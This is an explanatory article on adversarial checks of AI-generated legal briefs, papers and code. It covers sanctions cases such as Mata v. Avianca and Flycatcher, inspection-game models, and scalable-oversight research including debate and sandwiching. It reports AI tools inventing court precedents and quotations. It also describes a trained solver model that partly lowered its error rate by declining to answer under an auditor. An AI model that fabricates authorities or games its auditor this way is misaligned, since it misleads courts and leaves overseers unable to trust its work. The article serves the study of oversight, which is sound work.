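# Opposing lawyers, peer reviewers and code reviewers as a check on AI-generated work

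## What it means for a sceptical party to check AI-generated work

People now give AI-generated briefs, papers and code to readers who have some reason to doubt them: opposing lawyers, peer reviewers, and the maintainers who decide which changes enter a software project. These readers carry out an adversarial check, an examination of work by someone who did not produce it and who either gains from finding fault with it or has the job of doing so.

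The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline in a New York federal court. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss Roberto Mata's claim as too late. Mata's lawyers filed a response on 1 March that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. The court ran its own search, could not find several of the cases either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. The lawyers filed excerpts, but ChatGPT had written six of the supposed decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done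 soon after Avianca's reply.

### The four parts of an adversarial check

An adversarial check needs a party with a reason to look for errors, access to the work, a judge who can rule on what that party finds, and a consequence for the producer if the ruling goes against them. All four were present in *Mata*. Peer review and code review have only weak forms of some of these, and litigation also has gaps.

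Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check AI-generated work. Avianca wanted the suit against it dismissed, so its lawyers gained from every precedent they could discredit. Peer reviewers and code maintainers are sceptics rather than opponents. A peer reviewer is usually an unpaid volunteer who gains nothing when a paper fails. A maintainer often wants the proposed change to work, but has reason to be careful because they will have to live with any bug that gets in. Even opposing lawyers may fail to point out errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which Judge Hector LaSalle asked one side's lawyer why they had not told him about the other side's erroneous citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing counsel often point out invented cases, but sometimes judges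 discover them.

Code reviewers have the most access to the work they check. A maintainer can read every line of a pull request (a proposed change that someone submits for review), run it and compare it with the rest of the project, but maintainers have limited time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since a maintainer can read carefully and write nothing. An opposing lawyer receives the whole brief and can look up the decisions in it, but this can be expensive. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query, and most self-represented litigants (parties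 without a lawyer) have no subscription. Peer reviewers tend to have the least access. They see only the manuscript and whatever data or code the authors chose to supply, so they often cannot rerun an analysis they doubt.

A court is the strongest judge because it is independent of both sides and can compel an answer, as Castel did when he ordered Mata's lawyers to file the decisions they had cited. In peer review, the decision falls to an editor or, at large conferences, an area chair, who relies heavily on what the reviewers wrote. The program chairs of ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, had to make 13,763 decisions based on 76,139 reviews. Code review is weakest on this point because the maintainer who examines a change usually also decides whether to accept it, and nobody above the maintainer can overrule a bad approval.

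The consequences of being caught also vary. Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who files a paper vouches for its legal claims after a reasonable inquiry. A court may order the offender to pay the other side's legal fees, but the sanction may be no larger than deterrence requires, so an opponent cannot count on recovering the cost of checking. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their fees, and the $5,000 went to the court. At ICLR, the chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference. A maintainer can usually only refuse the pull request, and a contributor who produced it with AI in a few minutes loses little.

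Opposing counsel work to win for their clients, reviewers to help select and improve papers, and maintainers to keep software working. None of these roles was designed as a check on AI, so the people in them catch AI errors as a by-product, and only as far as doing so serves their original purpose. Avianca's lawyers, for example, could argue that the suit was filed too late, and the court eventually dismissed it for that reason, so they might have won without mentioning any false citations. The lawyer who files a document is responsible for verifying it. Liu and colleagues note that when that lawyer fails to do so, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, whom the courts themselves consider badly placed to do it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a purpose-built check, the comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and asks the people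 responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can.

### Scalable oversight and debate

AI safety researchers have worked on planned checks for about a decade, under the name of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) sets out the usual framing, in which a weaker but trusted judge tries to evaluate the output of a powerful model it cannot trust. The judge may be a person or another model.

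Bowman and colleagues studied this with existing systems, using a design called sandwiching. The researcher chooses a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. Participants work with the model but without expert help, and expert knowledge is used only at the end, to score the result. In their trial, the researchers scored answers to multiple-choice questions against the known correct ones. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial was small, with results from four people on each of two tasks.

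Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Each system learns only to win. The method depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a judge could reach the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

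Debate was designed to have an opponent, a judge and a consequence, while the older institutions have them by accident. But those institutions are in daily use, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI lab uses such protocols in production. They also argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. Courts have had this problem with citations to nonexistent cases, which any lawyer can understand are false once somebody looks them up.

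### Errors that are cheap or costly to confirm

Avianca's lawyers reported two kinds of error in their reply. Most of the cited cases did not exist, which anyone with a legal database can confirm in minutes. The others existed but did not support the argument, and to confirm that, someone has to read each decision, work out what the court held and compare it with what the brief claims. Checks on research differ in the same way. A reference either leads to a real work by the right authors or does not, as *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) points out, while a technical claim often takes an expert to assess. A flawed analysis may look sound until someone repeats it, and a subtle bug may appear only on an input that nobody thought to try.

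The judge bears this burden too. One of the invented decisions in *Mata* was easy to disprove, because the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it did not exist. An argument over what a real case stands for is harder to settle, because lawyers routinely stretch precedents. Judge Castel cited earlier authority that a merely incorrect statement of law does not justify sanctions under Rule 11. Misstatements of real cases are therefore harder to find and less likely to be penalised.

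Liu and colleagues sorted the faults they saw in real court filings into five types:

- a citation to a case that does not exist
- a case name attached to the citation of a different case
- a wrong page reference
- a quotation whose exact words do not appear in the decision
- a real case that does not support the claim

The list is only roughly ordered from easiest to hardest to check. When Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find planted examples, it caught 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. For many decisions, the page numbers are available only through the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, so an error can be hard to catch because the checker lacks access to the source, as well as because the point of law is subtle.

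Some invented references also take a lot of work to expose. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of them carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reader who looked it up would have found a real paper and probably stopped checking.

### Detection rate and precision

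Two numbers measure how well a checker works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of errors in the work that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the errors it reports that are real.

When errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's alarms are false. Suppose a set of briefs contains 200 citations, ten of them fabricated, and a checker raises 16 alarms, eight of them on fabricated citations. The detection rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the precision is 8/16, or 50%. If the same checker reviews 2,000 citations, again with ten fabrications, and flags genuine citations at the same rate as before (8 in 190), it will raise about 84 false alarms alongside its eight true ones. The detection rate is still 80%, but the precision falls to about 9%.

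In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors with a precision of 40.8%, so about three in five of its alarms were false. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%) but had higher precision (76.1%). To balance the test, the researchers had put errors into half of their excerpts from briefs. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so both systems would probably have lower precision there.

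A detection rate alone can make a tool look better than it is. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a reference checker flagged 94 of 100 citations known to be fabricated. The test set contained no genuine citations, so it could not measure the checker's precision, and a program that flagged every citation would have scored 100.

False alarms also take up people's time. The automated search at ICLR would flag, for instance, a real paper whose foreign title the authors had translated into English. The organisers therefore had at least three people look at every flagged submission before rejecting any. False alarms also forced İlter to correct a published result. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. In November, after rechecking the same papers from their source files, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.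 Most of the original alarms occurred because his software had garbled citations while reading them from PDF files. The first automated pass of the new audit flagged 49 references, of which only five were fabricated, and missed the other eight fabrications, giving a precision of 10% and a detection rate of 38%.

### Three sources of data

Evidence about these checks comes from records of caught errors, from audits and from planted-error studies.

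The main record for the courts is Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had more than 1,400 entries by May 2026. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that it covers only the instances in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Nobody knows how many false citations got through, so the list can't be used to calculate a detection rate. A rising count could mean more fabrication, more checking, or judges who are more willing to write about it. Comparisons between fields are also unreliable. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* notes that court errors are easier to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions. A shorter list for software would therefore not show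 that programmers make fewer mistakes.

In an audit, someone searches work that has already passed a check and counts what the check missed. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics, did this just before publication. Reviewers had already spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers had rejected the submissions that contained them. The final search found the same fault in over 100 more papers, all of which had been accepted. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number that reviewers caught, which is given only as "many".

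Audit results depend heavily on the tool and the definition. For the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 accepted papers with fabricated citations, about 1% of the total, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of accepted papers. They also counted citations of real works with badly wrong author lists, which may explain part of the gap. Both audits looked for errors that are easy to confirm. An audit for flawed analyses would require experts to review the papers again.

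In a planted-error study, the experimenters insert the errors themselves, so they know how many there are and can calculate the share that a checker detects. Liu and colleagues took most of their text from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and altered some of the citations. Their full collection has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, however. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, which is very different from the wholesale invention in *Mata*. Their excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. The AI checkers also found over ten citation mistakes that the human lawyers had made in the original text.

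## Why an opposing party looks for errors, and when it does not

Opposing lawyers have reason to check a brief only if they expect the check to be worth the effort, which depends on how often the other side files errors. How careful the other side is depends in turn on how often opponents check. Game theorists study this mutual dependence with the inspection game, usually played between a citizen who may break the law and an inspector who may check. Here, a filer may skip verifying an AI-written brief, and an opponent may check it.

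### The inspection game

The filer saves b by skipping verification and loses s if the opponent finds an error. A check costs the opponent c and finds an existing error with probability d. The opponent gains g from finding an error and loses l if an error goes uncorrected, because the court may rely on it. To keep the algebra short, suppose that every unverified brief contains an error and every verified brief is clean.

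Let p be the share of briefs that contain an error, d the chance that checking finds an error when there is one, g the opponent's gain from finding it, and l the opponent's loss from missing it. An opponent who does not check expects to lose pl. An opponent who checks pays c, gains g with probability pd, and loses l with probability p(1 − d). The expected benefit of checking is therefore pd(g + l) − c, and checking is worthwhile when this is positive. If opponents check a share q of briefs, a filer who skips verification saves b but has an expected loss of qds, where s is the filer's loss when an opponent finds an error.

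Neither side can settle on one choice. If opponents checked every brief, filers would verify everything, opponents would find nothing and stop checking, and filers would start skipping again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Setting both expected gains to zero gives:

p = c / (d(g + l))

q = b / (ds)

This result does not require anyone to choose at random. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, also treat the two rates as the shares of a population that make each choice. They derive the simpler case in which an inspection always detects a crime (d = 1) and the inspector loses nothing when a crime goes undetected (l = 0). The crime rate then equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for detecting a crime.

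The penalty s appears only in the formula for q, so a larger penalty on the filer makes opponents check less but leaves the error rate unchanged. A larger reward for the opponent does reduce errors. This contradicts the usual view of deterrence, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces to the economist Gary Becker. In Becker's account, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the size of the punishment, so a larger punishment always deters if the chance of detection is fixed. But when opponents see that filers have become more careful, they have less reason to check, and the chance of detection falls until filers again benefit from being less careful.

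An example with invented numbers illustrates how large these effects can be. Verification would cost the filer $900 (b), and an error the opponent finds costs the filer $5,000 (s). A check costs the opponent $600 (c) and finds nine errors in ten (d = 0.9). The opponent gains $4,000 (g) from exposing an error and loses $2,000 (l) if one goes uncorrected.

| Invented scenario | Briefs with an error | Briefs the opponent checks | Briefs with an error that stands |
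|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 11.1% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Penalty doubled to $10,000 | 11.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Opponent's gain doubled to $8,000 | 6.7% | 20% | 5.5% |
| Cost of a check cut to $60 | 1.1% | 20% | 0.9% |

Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking, so slightly more errors get through. Cutting the cost of a check has the largest effect, although opponents check no more often than before. At the old error rate, a $60 check would be so profitable that opponents would check everything, and filers would respond by verifying their work. Errors have to fall to a tenth of the old rate before opponents are again indifferent between checking and not checking.

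### When the penalty matters and when nobody checks

Once the penalty is large enough to deter a filer who expects a check, raising it further does not reduce errors. With the starting numbers, a penalty below $1,000 would not outweigh the $900 saved by skipping verification, even if opponents checked every brief, so every filer would skip it. Raising the penalty from $900 to $1,100 would cut the error rate from 100% to 11%, where it would stay at any higher penalty.

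The opponent has a similar threshold. If c is greater than d(g + l), a check loses money on average even when the brief is certain to contain an error. In a small dispute where g and l add up to $500, the most an opponent can expect from a $600 check is $450. Opponents therefore don't check, and filers have no reason to verify. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a further effect of this situation. In its model, a buyer who finds inspection too expensive pays every producer according to the average quality of the work on offer. If that payment is less than careful work costs to produce, careful producers leave and only the cheap, AI-heavy ones remain.

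Better AI tools can also push the game past this threshold. If only half of unverified briefs contain an error and the other starting numbers are unchanged, twice as many filers skip verification and the error rate is still 11%. If only one unverified brief in ten contains an error, a check is worth $540 to the opponent but costs $600, so opponents stop checking and every filer skips verification. Errors then go uncaught in 10% of briefs, up from 9.1% at the start, even though the tool has become much more reliable.

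Agarwal and colleagues raise the same concern about AI training. In their version of the game, one model (the solver) produces an answer and another (the auditor) decides whether to challenge it. Once the solver seems reliable, the auditor has less reason to check. As in the game between lawyers, a harsher penalty for the solver changes only how often the auditor checks. The game also penalizes the auditor for challenging a correct answer, which raises the equilibrium error rate by making auditors reluctant to challenge anything.

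Their remedy is to keep adjusting the rewards during training. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on programming problems with a small coding model, and the share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. Under two fixed reward schemes, it stayed at about 60%. But they trained each version only once, and part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On a separate set of problems, the solver with adjusted rewards declined much more often and solved fewer problems than one of the fixed-reward versions.

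### Do larger penalties reduce errors in practice?

Political scientists and economists have argued about the penalty result since George Tsebelis proposed it in 1989. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) notes that many field studies did not find less crime where punishment was harsher, and that the inspection game could explain why. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that Tsebelis's argument holds only in some cases.

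In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who did better than they did, rather than reasoning their way to an equilibrium. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and in a finite population chance eventually leads everyone on each side to make the same choice. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are high or only slightly above the gain from crime than when they are intermediate.

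When there were very few inspectors for each citizen, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start, not on the penalty. If crime was so rare that inspection was not worthwhile, inspectors stopped inspecting and crime became dominant. Litigation is not much like this, because lawyers act as both filers and opponents, in roughly equal numbers. Peer review and open-source software may be closer, because a few reviewers or maintainers can face work from many producers.

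Fines in American courts have risen, but the increase isn't a clear test of the model. According to Bloomberg Government, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025, and in December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500. Between September and December, the number of cases Charlotin added to his database each day rose from two or three to five or six. The model is consistent with fines and errors rising together, but so is the simpler explanation that more people were using AI. Opposing lawyers had also begun to ask for their fees, which should reduce errors according to the model.

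### Where the model fails

In the model, the filer knows that skipping verification is risky, but many early filers did not know this. Bloomberg Government notes that when invented cases first appeared, lawyers could plausibly say they had no idea AI could make things up. A penalty cannot deter people who do not know they are taking a risk, so their error rate does not depend on how often opponents check. As long as that rate is above the equilibrium level, opponents should check every brief. The model should fit better as knowledge of the problem spreads, although lawyers who know that AI makes things up may still underestimate how often it does.

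The model also leaves out the judge, who sometimes finds errors without help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the court catches one in ten of the errors that opponents miss. Opponents then check about 10% of briefs instead of 20%, because the court already gives filers some reason to verify their work. The error rate rises slightly, from 11.1% to 11.5%, because an opponent who doesn't check has less to lose when the court might catch the error anyway. With the starting penalty, filers would verify everything without pressure from opponents only if the court caught more than 18% of errors by itself.

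The model explains little about unpaid checkers. For peer reviewers, g and l are both close to zero, so by these formulas they would never check anything. They do find errors, presumably out of professional duty or interest in the subject. The model fits maintainers better, since their l is large even when g is zero.

### Why a court might want two partisans

The inspection game assumes there is an opponent. Economists have also asked why a court should rely on opposing parties when it could appoint a neutral investigator. Three models are especially influential, and each depends on assumptions that can fail for AI-generated work.

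*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) in which interested parties report to a decision maker and can hide information but not falsify it. A sophisticated decision maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. An unsophisticated one learns only what somebody presents, and so benefits from hearing parties who want different things, since each has reason to disclose what the other would hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that for all the information to come out, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

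The model assumes that parties cannot falsify evidence, and an invented precedent violates that assumption. The model still applies once an opponent has discovered the fabrication, because the opponent wants the court to know about it. But it also assumes that the parties already have their information, so it cannot explain why anyone would make the effort to look for a fabrication.

A party that has evidence may still not present it if doing so is expensive. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding an opponent can then leave the judge worse off. Suppose a judge will put a client's chance of being right at 40% if the client's lawyer stays silent. The lawyer has evidence that would raise this to 50%, and presenting it costs as much as ten points are worth, so without an opponent the lawyer is just willing to present it. Now add an opponent with independent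 information. The lawyer believes the true figure is 50%, and so expects the opponent's evidence or silence to move the judge part of the way there on average, say to 44%. Presenting the evidence now gains only six points, so the lawyer stays silent. If hiding evidence is expensive instead, for example because concealment is fined, the effect reverses and each party's disclosures encourage the other's.

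Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider the effort that searching for evidence takes. As Beniers and colleagues explain, the decision maker in their model cannot verify how hard anyone worked, and can base rewards only on the final decision. This makes it hard to motivate one neutral investigator to search on behalf of both sides. Evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, so finding both leads to the same decision, and therefore the same reward, as finding nothing.

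Suppose a search on either side has a 50% chance of turning up evidence. An investigator who searches for one side gets a one-sided result half the time. Searching for both gives the same odds of a one-sided result, so the second search takes effort without making a reward more likely. Two advocates avoid this problem if each is rewarded only when their own side wins. Each wins outright one time in four, so if a search costs $1,000, a reward of $4,000 just covers it.

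This argument best explains why opposing lawyers find errors that a neutral reader would miss. It too assumes that nobody can forge evidence. Beniers and colleagues object that if both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up. To prevent this, the decision maker must also pay for draws, and so pays more than the search costs. Having the advocates take turns reduces the overpayment but makes the decision slower or the search less complete. Courts already work partly this way, since an opponent can read a brief before deciding what to check.

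Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared opposing parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. Even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure does better, because the arbitrator can decide which side has to prove its case. If a party fails to prove something it should be able to prove, the failure is informative. The judge in *Mata* reasoned this way when he ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, since anyone who relies on a real case should be able to supply a copy. In an earlier version, Shin (1996) also found that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's information.

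*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither an adversarial court nor an ideal neutral investigator is always better. In its model, the court compares the best piece of evidence from each side, while the investigator averages all the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no bias. Giving the parties more ways to attack each other may not help. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, presents a model in which questioning designed to show that an opponent withheld something makes court decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

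Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, object that all three theories assume a disinterested judge. They also calculate what is lost when parties hide damaging evidence. Suppose two searches each have a 50% chance of revealing the truth. An honest investigator who carries out both will reveal it 75% of the time. If each party carries out one, the court learns the truth only 50% of the time, because the party it would hurt hides it. But the parties can appeal against a biased decision, and they are better at spotting one when they have gathered the evidence themselves. Iossa and Palumbo therefore favour letting the parties gather evidence when the judge has wide discretion, and using a neutral investigator when strict rules limit what the judge can decide.

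A lawyer who finds a false citation in the other side's AI-generated brief has strong reason to report it. If the citation is in a brief they have already filed themselves, they stand to lose from its exposure and have reason to hope that nobody notices.

### Paying whoever reports a fabricated case

In July 2025 Dazza Greenwood, who co-chairs an MIT task force on the use of generative AI in law, proposed that courts give the first person to report a fabricated case the money from the resulting sanction (Belanger, 2025, *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Ars Technica). Opposing parties could claim the money, and so could other officers of the court, including lawyers not involved in the lawsuit. Greenwood hoped lawyers would stop filing unchecked work if they knew somebody would always check it. The scheme would cost courts little because the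 offender would pay.

In the inspection game, paying the sanction to the opponent turns a penalty into a reward. The $5,000 sanction in *Mata* went to the court, so it raised s and left g unchanged. If the opponent had received it, the starting numbers would give a total gain of $9,000 and an error rate of about 6%, down from 11%. A larger sanction would then reduce errors further, because it would increase the opponent's gain. A $10,000 sanction would bring the error rate to about 4%.

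In the model, opponents would check 20% of briefs if the sanction were $5,000, and only 10% if it were $10,000. They would not check every brief, because filers would then stop making errors and there would be no bounties to collect. The scheme could still work well, as long as filers believed that a check was likely enough.

Letting outsiders compete for the bounty would help when the opponent has no lawyer or cannot afford a legal database. But only the first person to report a case gets paid, so several people may do the same search, and each will expect to earn less as more people join. Agarwal and colleagues warn of similar problems with several auditors, including free-riding and needless challenges. A court would also have to discourage false reports, perhaps by charging for them, and would have no money for the bounty if the offender could not pay. Software companies already run comparable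 schemes, called bug bounties, for people who report security flaws.

A bounty for fabricated cases would reward lawyers only for finding errors that are easy to confirm. Lawyers who wanted the money would check whether each case existed and might spend less time checking whether the real ones supported the argument. Courts could extend the bounty to misrepresented cases, but they would then have to rule on many more disputes about what a precedent means.

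Making checks cheaper may do more to reduce errors. In the same article, Peter Henderson, who runs a Princeton research group on AI and law, called for a free central collection of case law so that anyone could verify a citation. In the example above, cutting the cost of a check from $600 to $60 lowered the error rate to about 1%. If checks still cost $600, the court would need to pay a bounty of $54,000 per error to get the same result.

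## Court filings: how opposing lawyers find fabricated authorities

Lawyers have to answer an opposing brief, so they look up the authorities that matter to its argument. This can expose a fabrication even when nobody suspects AI. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) advises lawyers to check everything the other side cites, including statutes, articles and expert reports. A case missing from Westlaw or LexisNexis may well not exist, and the docket (a court's list of the documents filed in a case) can help establish whether it does. If the case exists, the lawyer still has to check that it comes from the right court, contains the quoted words and supports the point.

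A lawyer who finds an error can either list it in their response, so that the filer and the judge learn of it at the same time, or first write to the filer and ask for a correction. If the filer does nothing, Barago recommends telling the court before it spends time looking for cases that don't exist. A judge who takes up the matter usually issues an order to show cause, which gives the filer a deadline to explain why the court should not punish them. A hearing may follow. The judge can then issue a warning, impose a fine, strike the brief from the record, make the filer pay the other side's legal fees or, in extreme cases, end the lawsuit.

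### Prince Global: a correction within days

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. According to Legal Cheek, the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

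*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) is Sullivan & Cromwell's letter of apology to the judge, dated Saturday 18 April. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote it, had learned of the errors on Thursday evening and called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them. He promised a corrected motion the same day. A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 passages in the motion, whose errors include wrong page numbers and misquoted decisions. Dietderich attributed some of the errors to AI and others at least partly to people.

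Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules that should have prevented this. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm has a separate procedure for reviewing citations. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed both kinds of error.

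The motion also asked for some orders *ex parte*, meaning before the other side had notice of the request. A judge who grants such an order hears from only one party, so no opponent can check the authorities first.

### Flycatcher: a default judgment

In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who found the errors was on the same side of the lawsuit as the lawyer who made them. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued online sellers for trademark infringement. On 20 June 2025 two of them, Top Experience and Affable Avenue, filed separate motions to dismiss the suit. Two days later Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, with a list of false citations in Affable's brief. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief by the next afternoon and said he would otherwise have an ethical duty to tell the court.

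According to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Feldman replied that he could not verify some of the citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and he asked MacMull to check a revised draft for him. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely said that he had already told the court about the errors. On 26 June MacMull himself wrote to the judge, listing at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them.

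Judge Failla ordered Feldman to show cause. His response was a day late and included a passage about scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. A letter he filed three days later was so different in style that she examined both documents more closely. She found that a quotation he had attributed to the *Mata* decision came from an article on a law firm's website.

In August, while the sanctions question was still pending, Feldman submitted another brief. MacMull reported that it cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The page references led to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet stores. Feldman had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein* case, which he and other lawyers in the lawsuit had already cited correctly. At the hearing he admitted under oath that he had not fully checked the citations in his first brief. He had run it through several AI tools instead.

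On 5 February 2026, Failla struck Affable's motion and entered a default judgment against the company, so it lost without a ruling on the merits. She considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, whom he had harmed, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected his errors and whether he was likely to repeat them. All five factors counted against him. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue its lawyer for malpractice.

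MacMull reported the fabricated authorities, although Flycatcher gained most from this judgment. MacMull's client, like Affable, wanted the suit dismissed, so it got little obvious benefit from discrediting Affable's brief. He said he acted out of professional duty, a motive the inspection game doesn't include.

Failla gave MacMull permission to apply for his fees. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. The judge had already ended the case against his client, and said the lawyer had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. Law360's summary does not name the case, but the details match *Flycatcher*, so this is very probably MacMull's award. If so, the order came 16 months after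 MacMull's first email.

### Williams v. Honl: fees for the respondent

The opening brief in *Williams v. Honl* cited real cases but misrepresented them, which made it harder to check. Carol Williams's lawyer filed it in her appeal to the Oregon Court of Appeals. The lawyer for Tracy Honl, the respondent, pointed out in the answering brief that some of the cases did not say what the opening brief claimed. Williams's lawyer then asked to file an amended brief "in light of Respondent's answering brief", without explaining what had gone wrong. The court checked the citations itself, struck the opening brief and ordered Williams's lawyer to show cause. The lawyer admitted that she had used generative AI and had not checked its quotations against the decisions.

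In *Williams v. Honl*, Lagesen (2026) found that the brief had misused six of the nine cases it cited. An appendix to the opinion lists many of the problems and who noticed them. Honl's lawyer had challenged the use of three cases. The court added at least two more, one with an invented quotation and one that the brief had interpreted implausibly. Honl's lawyer may have noticed those as well and decided that three were enough, since an opponent can defeat an argument without finding every error in it.

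The court ordered Williams's lawyers to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work by Honl's lawyer and her assistant. The two had spent most of that time writing the answer, which took longer than usual because they had to search for quotations that did not exist, reread cases and confirm their own understanding of the law. The award covered the whole answer because Honl would have to pay for another one when Williams filed a new brief.

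Chief Judge Lagesen declined to dismiss the appeal because nothing suggested that Williams had encouraged the use of false authorities. Failla, by contrast, held Affable responsible for what its lawyer, Feldman, had done. Apparently neither client had written the briefs, but Feldman had kept filing false citations after several warnings.

### How fee awards work

Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must send the motion to the filer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the document in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. Otherwise, a judge who agrees that the filer broke the rule can order the filer to pay the opponent's fees. When a judge acts without a motion, as in *Mata*, a fine under Rule 11 goes to the court. Failla also acted on her own initiative, and she relied on the court's inherent powers and a separate statute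 to let MacMull seek fees.

*Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an Arizona employment case that Barago describes, shows how a Rule 11 motion works. The defendant's lawyers found fabricated citations in several of the plaintiff's filings, including the original complaint. The plaintiff's lawyers filed several corrections but did not fix everything, and blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier draft. The defence then asked for sanctions. On 31 March 2026 the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to pay for the time the defence spent identifying the false citations and preparing the motion.

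The 21-day period encourages filers to correct mistakes quickly. But a filer who corrects everything in time owes the opponent nothing under this part of Rule 11, even if the opponent's check was expensive.

To recover fees, opponents must also show that they spent time dealing with the fabricated citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out that the plaintiff had cited nonexistent cases. A third defendant's lawyer asked for fees only after the court ordered an explanation. The judge refused because there was no evidence that this lawyer had spent any particular amount of time on the false citations. Self-represented parties in Oregon cannot recover attorney fees at all, according to Lagesen, although they may lose just as much time.

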